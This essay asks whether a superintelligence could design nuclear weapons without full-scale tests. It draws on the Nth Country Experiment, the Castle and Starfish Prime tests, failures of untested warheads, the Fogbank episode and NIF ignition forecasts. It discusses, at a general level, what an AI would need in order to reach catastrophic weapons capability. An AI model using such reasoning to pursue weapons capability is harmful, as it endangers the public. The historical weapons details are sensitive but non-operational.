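When officials later asked whether any three physicists could have done what these three novices did, James Frank of Livermore suggested not, because the laboratory was highly selective and the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports his answer and gives the clearest account of the project.

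The three designers could read anything unclassified. By the 1960s that included a large literature on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, most of which had not existed when Los Alamos began. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists had not known. The designers named both the literature and this knowledge as advantages.

A committee of senior Livermore staff stood in for the laboratories and workshops a real country would have. If the designers wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, or needed a long calculation, they wrote down exactly what they wanted, and the committee sent back a written answer. In 1965 the designers asked for tests of one component this way, and after an imaginary test that autumn they adopted its second version with small changes. They never met the committee to discuss the physics, because Frank worried that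 a raised eyebrow might give something away.

An AI system with a library and a laboratory that answered its messages would be in much the same position as the designers, who disliked the arrangement. Writing a clear request took them a long time, and the answers were easy to misread. Early on, they put off some questions because they did not want to look foolish. Near the end, they skipped one request (its purpose is redacted) to finish sooner, but convincing themselves that their own estimates were good enough took considerably longer than the request would have.

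Livermore had planned for the experiment to last one year. The designers had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted their final report a year later. They spent three person-years on the work, far less than the effort at Los Alamos took.

In the autumn of 1965 the designers had a complete design but could not tell how much they were missing. They felt they should finish certain calculations before submitting it, and thought this would take a month or two. The calculations took most of a year and gave them what they called a completely new level of understanding. They wrote that they would have submitted a design based on what they understood in 1965 if they had known how long the calculations would take.

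### How Livermore judged the design

In April 1967 the laboratory worked out what would have happened if someone had built and detonated the bomb. The government has removed the result from the public version of the report. Decades later Dobson told journalists that Frank had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. In the State Department memorandum *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton called the design workable and saw fairly serious implications for arms control.

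Two weapons designers at Livermore, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were more critical. Much of their review is also missing, but in the surviving part they report that the three had two numbers that differed from the results of the laboratory's own programs, which the three had not been allowed to use. The yield was extremely sensitive to one of the quantities involved, so Eby and Germain thought the three had unwarranted confidence in their predicted yield.

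These verdicts are compatible, since "the same order of magnitude" covers a wide range. Like the physicists before Trinity, the three seem to have designed a device that would explode, but with only a poor idea of its yield. A weapon of uncertain yield may be enough for a government that wants to frighten its neighbours.

The designers believed that their bomb was credible without a test. They could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one, although they admitted that they had once felt the same about the simpler weapon and that more study might change their minds. (In 1954, at the Castle Bravo test, professionals with years of experience had badly underestimated a hydrogen bomb.)

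The experiment has a large gap as evidence for design by pure calculation, because nobody built anything. The judges also relied on calculation, but their laboratory had taken part in hundreds of nuclear tests and could compare its programs with the results. The committee drew on the same experience in its answers. The project therefore depended on earlier experiments for its library material, the committee's answers and the final verdict. The case is good evidence that talented people can design a kind of weapon that others have already built without running *new* full-scale tests, but it gives very little reason to think they could do the same for a kind that nobody has built.

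### Knowledge that nobody writes down

One of the experiment's rules let the designers assume that any material could be made in any shape, so they never had to find out whether a workshop could produce what they had drawn. According to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, much of the real difficulty lies in that step.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is not written down and that people learn by doing or from someone who has done it. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a textbook, for example. Tacit knowledge can disappear when the people who have it retire, even if the written records survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if all the weapons designers stopped work for two generations, their successors would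 have to reinvent the bomb, even with the old drawings.

The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to new recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, the work took several thousand staff, many of them busy with engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Even during final assembly of the Trinity device in the desert, two carefully machined parts would not fit, because the plutonium had warmed itself on the journey and expanded. Marshall Holloway, who was in charge of that stage, had the crew leave the warm part against the cold one for a minute or two, and then they fitted.

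MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The full essay, reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, describes nuclear tests as the way designers found out whose judgement was good. Many of them dreaded having to rely on computer simulation alone. They saw tests as a way to train designers as well as to check particular bombs.

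The third body of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other countries. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet programme set out to copy it, and after the war the British programme set out to copy the American design. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, both ended up doing something closer to reinventing the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after receiving the diagram.

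That delay is weaker evidence than it seems. The Soviet Union had no large reactor until 1948, so it could not have tested a plutonium bomb much sooner than it did, however skilled its designers were. The first bombs tested by the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes also all exploded. A critic could argue that some of them should have failed if tacit knowledge were such an obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this record seems at first to count against their view. They reply that each country had spent years acquiring the skills for itself, and that its first full-scale test succeeded after a great many smaller trials.

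The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against one half of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because three outsiders acquired a good deal of design judgement from documents and written replies, without an apprenticeship. Because of its rule about materials, the experiment didn't test the other half, which concerns the skills of the people who make the parts. A country can easily lose those skills even if it still has the original paperwork, as the United States discovered when it tried to make more of a warhead material known as Fogbank. Frank himself agreed with MacKenzie and Spinardi here. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on.

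A superintelligence could not learn tacit knowledge by reading the scientific record. It could work some of it out from theory, get some by questioning skilled people, and recover the rest through practice, mainly in small trials with materials and parts. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to expect many failed components, but a much weaker reason to expect a full-scale test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that earlier programmes have shown later ones how hard the task is, that relevant skills can come from civilian nuclear power or ordinary weapons work, and that there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb that works. South Africa took a simpler route by building six gun-type uranium bombs, the kind that Los Alamos had been willing to use untested. It dismantled them around 1990 without having exploded any.

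## What nuclear tests revealed that calculation had missed

South Africa could leave its bombs untested because it kept to the simplest kind. The United States wanted hydrogen bombs, and later warheads small enough for submarines and cruise missiles. It carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and some of the results astonished the people who had tried to predict them by calculation. The important question about each surprise is whether only a full-scale explosion could have revealed it, or whether a laboratory measurement or a more careful calculation would have been enough.

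### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb as its first stage to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The designers had predicted a yield of 5 to 6 megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and the largest of any American test.

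Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres). It irradiated more than 230 people on the atolls of Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik, 28 American servicemen on Rongerik, and the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All the fishermen suffered acute radiation sickness, and their radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The Americans took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, and many of the children there later developed thyroid tumours. These people were exposed partly because the planners had underestimated the yield, but also because high winds blew towards the inhabited atolls and the planners had badly underestimated how much fallout would travel that far.

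The usual explanation for the extra yield is the lithium in the fuel. A neutron that hits a lithium nucleus can release tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The rarer isotope, lithium-6, does this easily. Lithium-7, which makes up most natural lithium, does it only when the neutron is fast. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a hobby site, says that the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert, and that the tritium it released greatly increased the yield.

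Physicists could have discovered this reaction without a 15-megaton explosion. According to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024), by 1954 they knew enough about how excited lithium-7 nuclei break up that they should have expected tritium. But they had not observed the reaction, and few laboratories had a source of sufficiently fast neutrons.

G. M. Frye of Los Alamos published the first observation of the reaction on 1 March 1954, the day of the test. He put its likelihood at about a seventh of the modern value, though he had measured only one of the ways it can happen. By July his colleague R. G. Thomas had an estimate within 8 per cent of the modern value, based mostly on existing measurements. A laboratory experiment confirmed it before the end of the year.

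So far this example supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since someone who understood the nuclear physics of 1953 better could have predicted the reaction and estimated its strength fairly well.

But the lithium-7 explanation appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call it false. When scientists there calculated the Bravo explosion with the laboratory's modern programs, lithium-7 reactions did not contribute much to the yield. A scientist at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause was errors in the *equations of state*, which describe how a material responds to extreme pressure and heat, but they think the full reason may never be known.

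These calculations are in a restricted report, so outsiders cannot check them, but another test in the same series, Castle Union, gives them some independent support. It reportedly used fuel with very little lithium-7, and it too gave about twice its predicted yield.

If Bates and Chadwick are right, a brilliant reader who had spotted the lithium-7 reaction in 1953 would have corrected a small error and still missed the large one. The explosion revealed the large error but not its cause, because the total yield is a single number and many different mistakes could have made the prediction too low by the same amount. The designers knew they had treated lithium-7 crudely, so it was a plausible explanation, and it lasted seventy years, even in Los Alamos's own documents.

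It is therefore uncertain whether finding the missing fact required a full-scale explosion. Equations of state can be measured in smaller experiments, but in 1954 no laboratory could come near the pressures and temperatures inside a hydrogen bomb. Much of the reliability of the modern programs that ruled out lithium-7 as the explanation also comes from decades of further tests.

### Castle Koon and the rest of the series

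Five weeks after Bravo exceeded its predicted yield, the Castle Koon test of 7 April fell far short of its own. Koon was the first test of a hydrogen bomb designed by the new Livermore laboratory. The bomb's first stage worked, but its second barely burned. According to Sonicbomb, another hobby site, the predicted yield was 1 megaton and the actual yield was 110 kilotons, of which only about 10 came from fusion.

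Instruments recorded an unexpectedly long delay between the two stages. The reported cause was a simple design flaw that let neutrons from the first stage heat the second too early, so it compressed poorly. If that is correct, a more careful calculation could have caught the flaw, because the designers knew the first stage would give off neutrons and that hot material is harder to compress. They needed to think of the effect and have enough computing power to model it, and computing power was scarce in 1954. A superintelligence would have a large advantage in both. Livermore cancelled a related device planned for the same test series.

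People remember Bravo and Koon because they were extreme cases, so those two tests may make the designers' calculations look worse than they were. The whole Castle series is a fairer sample because it includes the lesser-known tests.

| Test, 1954 | Predicted megatons | Measured megatons | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
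| Koon, 7 April | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Union, 26 April | 3 to 4 | 6.9 | about 2 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 8 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Only Nectar came close to its predicted yield, though five of the six devices produced enormous explosions. The designers included some of the best physicists in the world, and they had a correct theory of how a hydrogen bomb works. But before Castle, the United States had exploded only one full-sized two-stage device, in 1952, with a different fuel. The series shows how well experts could predict a new kind of weapon with one earlier result to calibrate against.

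### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The bomb itself behaved as expected, but its electrical pulse was so much stronger than predicted that it drove some of the measuring instruments off their scales. In Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and disabled a telephone link.

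Physicists had known since the 1940s that a nuclear explosion gives off a radio pulse, but their estimates for an explosion in space left out the pulse's main cause. Gamma rays from the bomb travel down into the upper atmosphere, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons shoot forward at nearly the speed of light, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. Because huge numbers of them turn at almost the same moment, they act like an aerial hundreds of kilometres wide and send a sharp pulse to the ground. Conrad Longmire, a theorist at Los Alamos, worked this out after the test.

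Longmire used no new physics. Arthur Compton had described the collisions between gamma rays and electrons in 1923, and physicists had known since the nineteenth century that a magnetic field bends the path of a moving charge. Anyone who had thought to apply both to a nuclear explosion over the Pacific could have calculated the size of the pulse in 1961. This kind of model error is the easiest to correct. Of the surprises described here, it most strongly supports the view that better thinking can replace a full-scale test.

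To predict that the streetlights would fail, however, a physicist would also have had to know how Honolulu had wired them and how much current their fuses could take. If anyone had thought to check, engineers could have measured that with an artificial pulse and a few lamps.

Starfish Prime also left a belt of fast electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. President Kennedy had told reporters in May that James Van Allen, who discovered the natural radiation belts, did not expect the tests to affect them. The new electrons damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, which was launched the day after the explosion. Some of the electrons stayed for years. Three small American tests in 1958 had already shown that a nuclear explosion in space creates such a belt, but the Starfish Prime bomb was hundreds of times more powerful, and it was much harder to predict how many electrons it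 would trap and for how long.

### Warheads designed without tests

The United States stopped nuclear testing at the end of October 1958 and resumed in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had done so. During this moratorium, American designers had to rely on calculation and non-nuclear experiments. It was an unplanned trial of how designers with plenty of experience of full-scale tests would manage without them.

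Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) say in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that four of the 24 warhead designs in the 1961 stockpile turned out to have problems that only more nuclear tests could resolve. Five of ten new designs that entered service by 1964 developed such problems.

The clearest failure was the W52, the warhead for an army missile called Sergeant. In 1959 two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people and showed that the warhead's chemical explosive was too dangerous to handle. The laboratory replaced it with a safer, slightly weaker one and checked the new design with computer calculations and non-nuclear trials. The scientists were so confident in the design that they didn't test it promptly when the testing moratorium ended, and the W52 entered service in April 1962. When they exploded one, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little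 for military use. They redesigned the warhead and tested it successfully within three months.

In this case the laboratory had done the cheaper experiments, and they had not revealed the fault. Calculations on better computers might have revealed it. But in 1987, when computers were far more powerful than in 1960, Miller and colleagues wrote that experienced designers would still refuse to change a warhead's explosive without a nuclear test.

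Another fault appeared as some warheads aged, because they contained a radioactive component that decayed in storage. When Livermore tested an aged W45, it gave half the expected yield, as did an aged B43, a Los Alamos bomb. Scientists could easily calculate how fast the component decayed, but they had misjudged how much the decay would affect the explosion. The error affected seven designs at the two laboratories.

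Other problems were found without any explosion. Inspectors found that corrosion was jamming a safety mechanism in the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, so a large and growing share of the warheads would have been duds. During the moratorium, scientists reviewed data from earlier tests, realised that the tests had not covered the worst case, and discovered a possible safety flaw in the B28 bomb. They then used results from another old test to switch production to a safer design. A superintelligence could do that kind of work very well if it had the data.

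### The Livermore dispute

In 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether the United States still needed nuclear tests to keep its existing weapons reliable. The laboratory agreed only on condition that it could submit a second report alongside his (Marsh 1993, *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*). George Miller, who ran Livermore's weapons work, wrote that report with Paul Brown and Carol Alonso. The two reports came out in the same month and reached opposite conclusions.

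Miller and colleagues argued that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after entering service, and that in three-quarters of those cases testing had uncovered the problem. Their best example is the W80, a warhead for cruise missiles. Successful nuclear tests, extensive computer modelling and non-nuclear trials, some at low temperature, had shown its designers no sign of trouble. They then exploded one at the coldest temperature it was meant to withstand, just as the warhead was ready for deployment. The first stage gave a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the second. The designers modified the warhead and a further cold test succeeded, but in 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure from first principles.

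They also described the W68, a warhead for the Poseidon missile, which Livermore rebuilt because its explosive was decomposing. The laboratory had tested the replacement explosive years earlier, while developing the warhead, but the rebuilt version gave a lower yield than expected. Nobody could say whether the explosive, some other substituted material or a combination was responsible. Any designer working from a specification would be exposed to this kind of surprise, because the cause may have been a detail that the specification did not mention.

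Kidder (1987) thought this history proved much less. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, he reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited and concluded that their problems had little if any relevance to the weapons of 1987. He attributed most of the faults to deploying warheads without adequate testing, and thought the remedy was to test them properly first. He argued that the existing weapons had been tested this way and were robust enough for the country to rebuild them without new nuclear tests. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, his earlier reply to another critic, argued that the laboratories should identify and fix any weapons in the stockpile that had not been thoroughly tested.

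Miller and colleagues replied that no nuclear weapon is ever thoroughly tested. The laboratories usually exploded fewer than ten examples of a design over its lifetime, which is too few to produce useful statistics or to cover every temperature, age and kind of damage. Miller and colleagues also pointed out that the experts responsible for each faulty warhead had believed it was adequately tested.

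Kidder has the stronger argument about the W52, because nobody had exploded one with the new explosive. His case is weaker for the W80. He could fairly say that a proper programme would have included a cold test from the start, but the designers had looked for low-temperature problems with every cheaper method and missed the one that existed.

Who was right about the stockpile of 1987 hardly matters for a superintelligence designing a new weapon. If warheads failed because their makers had not tested them enough, then calculation and small experiments had not been an adequate substitute for nuclear tests. Kidder wanted to stop testing weapons that had already passed their tests, so his argument does not cover a new design that has never been tested.

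### How often the calculations were right

People are more likely to recount surprises than successes, and Miller and colleagues had a reason to collect them, because they were defending their own laboratory's testing programme. Their list of 15 faulty designs also contains fewer separate surprises than it seems. Seven of the designs shared the ageing problem, and at least one, the W79 artillery shell, had no hidden fault. Livermore knowingly deployed a simpler version of the W79 because a part was too hard to make, and needed a test when it later found another way to meet the original requirement. Only eight of the almost 300 tests that the United States carried out between 1970 and the late 1980s were to correct defects.

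The two camps largely agreed on the accuracy of predictions. Marsh, who wrote his report for the US Navy and favoured a test ban, called the record of predicting yields "remarkably good" and noted that new first stages had performed excellently in their first tests. Miller and colleagues also described their success with first-time predictions as high. A percentage would be far more useful than either description, but the contrast with 1954 is still striking.

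The two camps disagreed about what the good record meant. Marsh took it as a sign that the weapons tolerated small variations in materials and manufacture, as they would need to for rebuilt versions to work. Miller and colleagues attributed it to the experience of the people who made or checked the predictions, and to the fact that most new designs were cautious variations on old ones, with a generous margin for the first test. Performance fell short later, when the designers trimmed the margin to save weight or tried the device in extreme conditions.

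Both accounts can be true, and both are encouraging for a designer who wants to build a familiar device without testing it. The record is weaker evidence about unfamiliar devices. By the 1980s the laboratories could calibrate their models against hundreds of earlier explosions, so a typical prediction was about something only slightly different from what they had already measured. Computers had also improved enormously, and the record alone cannot show how much of the progress came from better computers and how much from the test data.

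Miller and colleagues report that predictions about what nuclear explosions do to other equipment have a much worse record. The military exposed missile warheads and their electronics to underground explosions to see whether they would survive. Every American strategic missile system except the Minuteman II had surprises in these tests, although engineers had often tried the equipment in simulators first. As in Honolulu, the outcome depended on details of ordinary hardware as well as the physics of the bomb.

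Selection can also make faults look rarer than they are. A fault that appears only in the cold, or after fifteen years in storage, is counted only if somebody tests a cold or old warhead. The laboratories rarely did this, so the number of faults they found is a minimum.

### What a country could build without testing

In a 2002 report, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, assessed what other countries could achieve under a test ban. They judged that even a country with little experience could develop simple, bulky fission weapons without a nuclear explosion. Lighter and more efficient weapons would require tests, and more ambitious designs would require larger ones.

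The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reached a similar conclusion. A country that wanted modern two-stage hydrogen bombs could not be confident in them without tests of several kilotons, which other countries would probably detect. Even Russia and China, which have conducted hundreds of tests between them, would be unlikely to deploy new strategic weapons that went beyond their test experience without several more explosions of that size.

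These are judgments about confidence, and a government deterring an enemy wants a great deal of it. An attacker who could accept a one-in-three chance of failure might skip tests that the Academies consider necessary. Miller and colleagues similarly thought that the United States could make its stockpile less dependent on testing, though not wholly free of it, if it accepted larger and heavier warheads. The 2002 report recommended giving the first stages of existing warheads more margin and changing the nuclear parts as little as possible.

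A superintelligence could follow that advice for a bomb of a known type. A new kind of weapon would be harder, because it could not tell how much margin was enough until it knew roughly how wrong its model might be. The designers of the Castle series put the likely yield of Bravo at between 4 and 8 megatons, and the actual yield was nearly twice the top of that range.

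## Simulation without full tests: warhead upkeep and fusion ignition

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, and since then its weapons designers have had no way to compare a predicted yield with a real one. They still have to vouch for thousands of ageing warheads, and they do so through *stockpile stewardship*, a programme Congress ordered in 1993. It relies on supercomputers, laboratory experiments and records of earlier tests. Each year the heads of the three weapons laboratories tell the government whether any warhead needs a nuclear test, and so far they have not asked for one.

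Stewardship is a long trial of simulation as a substitute for full-scale testing, but nobody can check the results because nobody explodes the warheads. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at the Livermore laboratory, offers a better test. Its designers use similar physics and programs to predict tiny fusion explosions. They then test those predictions by firing the laser, and their first big prediction proved badly wrong.

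### Calibrating to old explosions

A program that models a nuclear explosion has to follow shock waves, radiation and neutrons through materials at enormous pressures. No computer can track every atom, so the program uses approximate formulas, some of which contain numbers that nobody can calculate or measure precisely. Designers adjust these numbers until the program reproduces the result of an old test. They then change the simulated weapon, for instance by making one part thirty years older, and run the program again. They mainly trust the difference between the two runs, since an error that affects both equally will cancel.

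The errors reliably cancel only if the two weapons are alike. Suppose that a tested weapon's yield is proportional to the product of two quantities, and that the program has the first 20 per cent too high and the second 17 per cent too low. Because 1.2 × 0.83 is almost exactly 1, the program reproduces the test result almost exactly. If a new design's yield depends instead on the square of the first quantity, the program's answer is too high by a factor of 1.2² × 0.83, or about 20 per cent, and the match with the old test would not have revealed this error.

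Errors can also grow faster than the change that causes them. If the program leaves out an effect that grows with the square of the change, and a small change produces an error of 2 per cent, a change three times as large produces an error of 18 per cent. One ten times as large produces an error of 200 per cent, which makes the prediction worthless. Real errors need not follow this rule, and some appear suddenly, as when the W80 warhead failed in the cold.

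The laboratories express their confidence as a ratio, *M*/*U*. The margin *M* is the amount by which they expect a crucial quantity, such as the energy of the first stage, to exceed the minimum the weapon needs. *U* is the uncertainty in that margin. With a margin of 30 per cent and an uncertainty of 10 per cent, the ratio is a comfortable 3. If a redesign keeps the margin but triples the uncertainty, the ratio falls to 1 and the laboratory can no longer vouch for the weapon. *U* is the weak point because designers can estimate uncertainty only from effects they have thought of.

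Calibration can hide gaps in understanding for a long time. For decades, American designers worked around a discrepancy in their test data known as energy balance. Years after testing had stopped, a Livermore team led by the physicist Omar Hurricane explained it using old data, new experiments and better computers. The details are secret, but the episode counts in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares, because the United States had exploded hundreds of devices without finding the explanation.

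In practice the laboratories have stayed close to the designs they tested. In the 2000s the government considered a Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design meant to be reliable enough to enter service without a nuclear test. *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) describes three opposing positions. Some critics thought that the old warheads would last indefinitely with care and that an untested replacement would make a return to testing more likely. Others trusted neither the old warheads nor the replacement in the long run and wanted to resume testing. A third group thought that either would work without testing. Congress ended funding for the program in 2008.

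The next new warhead, the W93, is a more cautious project. A senior defence official told reporters in 2020 that it would draw on "previously nuclear-tested designs" and need no testing, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. That caution is some evidence about the limits of the programs, but not very strong, because the government has plenty of tested designs to choose from.

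### Fogbank

Staying close to a tested design requires the ability to make the same parts again. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, began to refurbish the W76, which American submarines carry. The W76 contains a secret material code-named Fogbank. The factory that produced it had closed, and only a small pilot plant was left.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated what happened next. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. It considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to produce. But the simulations that Los Alamos could run in 2000 were too crude to show conclusively that the substitute would behave in exactly the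 same way, and the Navy strongly preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. The agency was also sure that it could make Fogbank, having made it before. (Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.)

In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, so the first refurbished W76 arrived in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

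Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article in its own weapons journal, which The War Zone summarises. The new process yielded a purer material than the old one, without an impurity that the warhead needed. The original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered, so they never recorded or controlled it. Once the new team understood this, they changed the process to put the impurity back.

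In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said it had run into the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, but admitted that the loss of experienced staff had made the work harder. The agency may be right about the recipe, because following the written one was part of the problem. Fogbank is therefore an odd example of tacit knowledge, since the retired workers did not know the impurity's role either and could not have passed it on.

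The nuclear tests had shown that warheads containing the old material worked, but not which features of the material were responsible. A program calibrated to those tests could not identify those features either. A superintelligence reading the archive would have found nothing about the impurity's role. It might have suspected that purity mattered and asked somebody to compare an old sample with a new one. That would be an experiment, though a much smaller one than a nuclear test.

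Bad management also contributed to the Fogbank problem. The new factory opened a year late, and the pilot plant, where staff were meant to practise, lost its funding for a time. GAO thought that the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. By 2007 simulations had improved enough to give the laboratory more confidence in a substitute. Vartabedian, in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, reported in the Los Angeles Times that some arms-control advocates feared lost know-how would become an excuse to resume nuclear testing. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons, thought the newspaper had revived a problem that was already solved. A later delay to the W76 came from the system that arms and fires the warhead, and Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, pointed out that engineers can replace that system without a nuclear test.

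The same audit describes the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, in which the agency relied more directly on simulation to design one component. The component was a modest change to a bomb that the laboratories had known for decades. The agency assumed that modelling would be enough to design it properly and that a physical test would then succeed, so it scheduled no time for a second attempt. Some of the tests failed. The Air Force and reviewers from Livermore recommended delaying production for more testing, but the agency went ahead with production and agreed to do extra tests later.

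### Ignition on schedule

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder a few millimetres across. The inside of the cylinder gives off X-rays, which heat the surface of a tiny capsule and crush the hydrogen fuel within it. *Ignition* occurs when fusion reactions in the middle of the fuel heat it faster than it can cool, so that the burning spreads. The usual measure of success is *target gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. (The laser system uses far more energy than that, so even a high gain does not make NIF a power station.)

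The project had aimed for a gain above one since 2009, according to the American Institute of Physics's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). Livermore's simulations indicated that the first campaign, from 2010 to 2012, would reach it by producing more than a megajoule of fusion energy. But in 2005 JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the American government, had judged that early success in 2010 was possible but unlikely.

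The best experiments of the campaign released a few kilojoules, which is hundreds of times too little. Yet the pressure in the fuel was only two or three times too low. A simple sum shows how a moderate error in the conditions can become a huge error in the result. Suppose that each unit of heat in the fuel causes enough fusion to add *h* more units before it escapes. Those units cause more fusion in turn, and the total is

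1 + *h* + *h*² + *h*³ + … = 1/(1 − *h*).

If *h* is 0.5, fusion doubles the heat. At 0.90 it multiplies the heat by 10, and at 0.95 by 20, so a designer who gets *h* wrong by about 5 per cent can get the energy wrong by a factor of two. Once *h* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the fuel burns until it flies apart. Real fuel is more complicated, but it also has a threshold near which the energy rises steeply, and the designers were wrong about which side of it their capsule would fall on.

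Researchers spent years working out why. Some of the laser light scattered off the hot gas in the cylinder, and the X-rays pushed on the capsule less than the programs had predicted. The programs matched the measured speed of the implosions only when designers entered less laser power than the laser had delivered, and this adjustment didn't explain the discrepancy. The push was also uneven, which left the fuel lopsided and at a lower pressure. Small defects in the capsule grew as it collapsed, mixing some of the shell into the fuel and cooling it. One of the worst defects came from the extremely thin film that held the capsule in place, which designers had assumed would not matter.

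Of these problems, a better thinker in 2010 had the best chance of foreseeing the film's effect, because the designers knew the film was there and physicists had understood for decades how small bumps grow in an implosion. A designer with more computing power could also have simulated the whole capsule in three dimensions and fine detail, where Livermore usually had to assume a symmetrical shape. The scattering of the laser light is harder to predict because it depends on waves in the hot gas that are far smaller than the cylinder. Simulating all of them at once still takes too much computing power, so designers measure the scattering and adjust for it.

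NIF is a severe test of simulation because the laser had hardly any energy to spare. A more powerful laser could have crushed the capsule harder and tolerated more flaws. Most of the hydrogen bombs of 1954 had ample energy and exploded despite poor predictions. The first campaign's failure is therefore better evidence about devices that must work close to a threshold than about devices in general.

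### Twelve years of correction

Between 2012 and 2022 the researchers changed the laser pulse, the cylinder and the capsule in campaigns such as Bigfoot and Hybrid-B. They measured each implosion, corrected the programs and tried again. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) reported the first large gain, a shot in August 2021 that released eight times as much energy as the shots of the previous spring and 25 times the 2018 record.

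| Experiment | Fusion energy, megajoules |
|---|---|
| Best of the 2010–2012 campaign | a few thousandths |
| Record of 2018 | about 0.05 |
| Spring 2021 | about 0.16 |
| August 2021 | more than 1.3 |
| 5 December 2022 | 3.15 |
| February 2024 | 5.2 |
| 7 April 2025 | 8.6 |

The team tried to repeat the August 2021 shot several times, but the best repeat released only about half as much energy. Capsules made to the same design had different small flaws, which made a large difference near the ignition threshold. A modified design succeeded on 5 December 2022, releasing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5, according to OKdiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. Livermore had needed more than ten years longer than its simulations had suggested.

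### The forecast that came true

This time the laboratory had a forecast that took its earlier mistakes into account. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes a machine-learning model that gave the December shot a better than 70 per cent chance of ignition before the laser fired.

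Brian Spears, the Livermore physicist who led the work, had set out the general method years earlier in *Deep learning for physics*. The team first trains a neural network on the output of physics simulations, with penalties for answers that break physical principles. It then adjusts the network with experimental data, which makes the predictions more accurate and gives a measure of their uncertainty. The network's speed is useful because a single full simulation takes hours and a good forecast needs a great many of them.

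The experimental data came from NIF shots of 2021 and 2022, according to a press account that the blog post *Deep learning model successfully predicted ignition in inertial confinement fusion experiment* (2025) quotes. Those were the years of the disappointing repeats, which turned out to be very useful. Each one helped to show which combinations of flaws (an uneven push, say, together with some mixing) could account for what the instruments had recorded. The method gives each combination a weight according to how well it fits. It then applies all of the combinations to the new design and adds up the weights of those that still ignite:

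*P*(ignition) = Σ *wᵢ* × *gᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of combination *i*, the weights add up to 1, and *gᵢ* is 1 if the simulated gain is above one and 0 otherwise. If combinations with 74 per cent of the weight lead to ignition, the forecast is 74 per cent.

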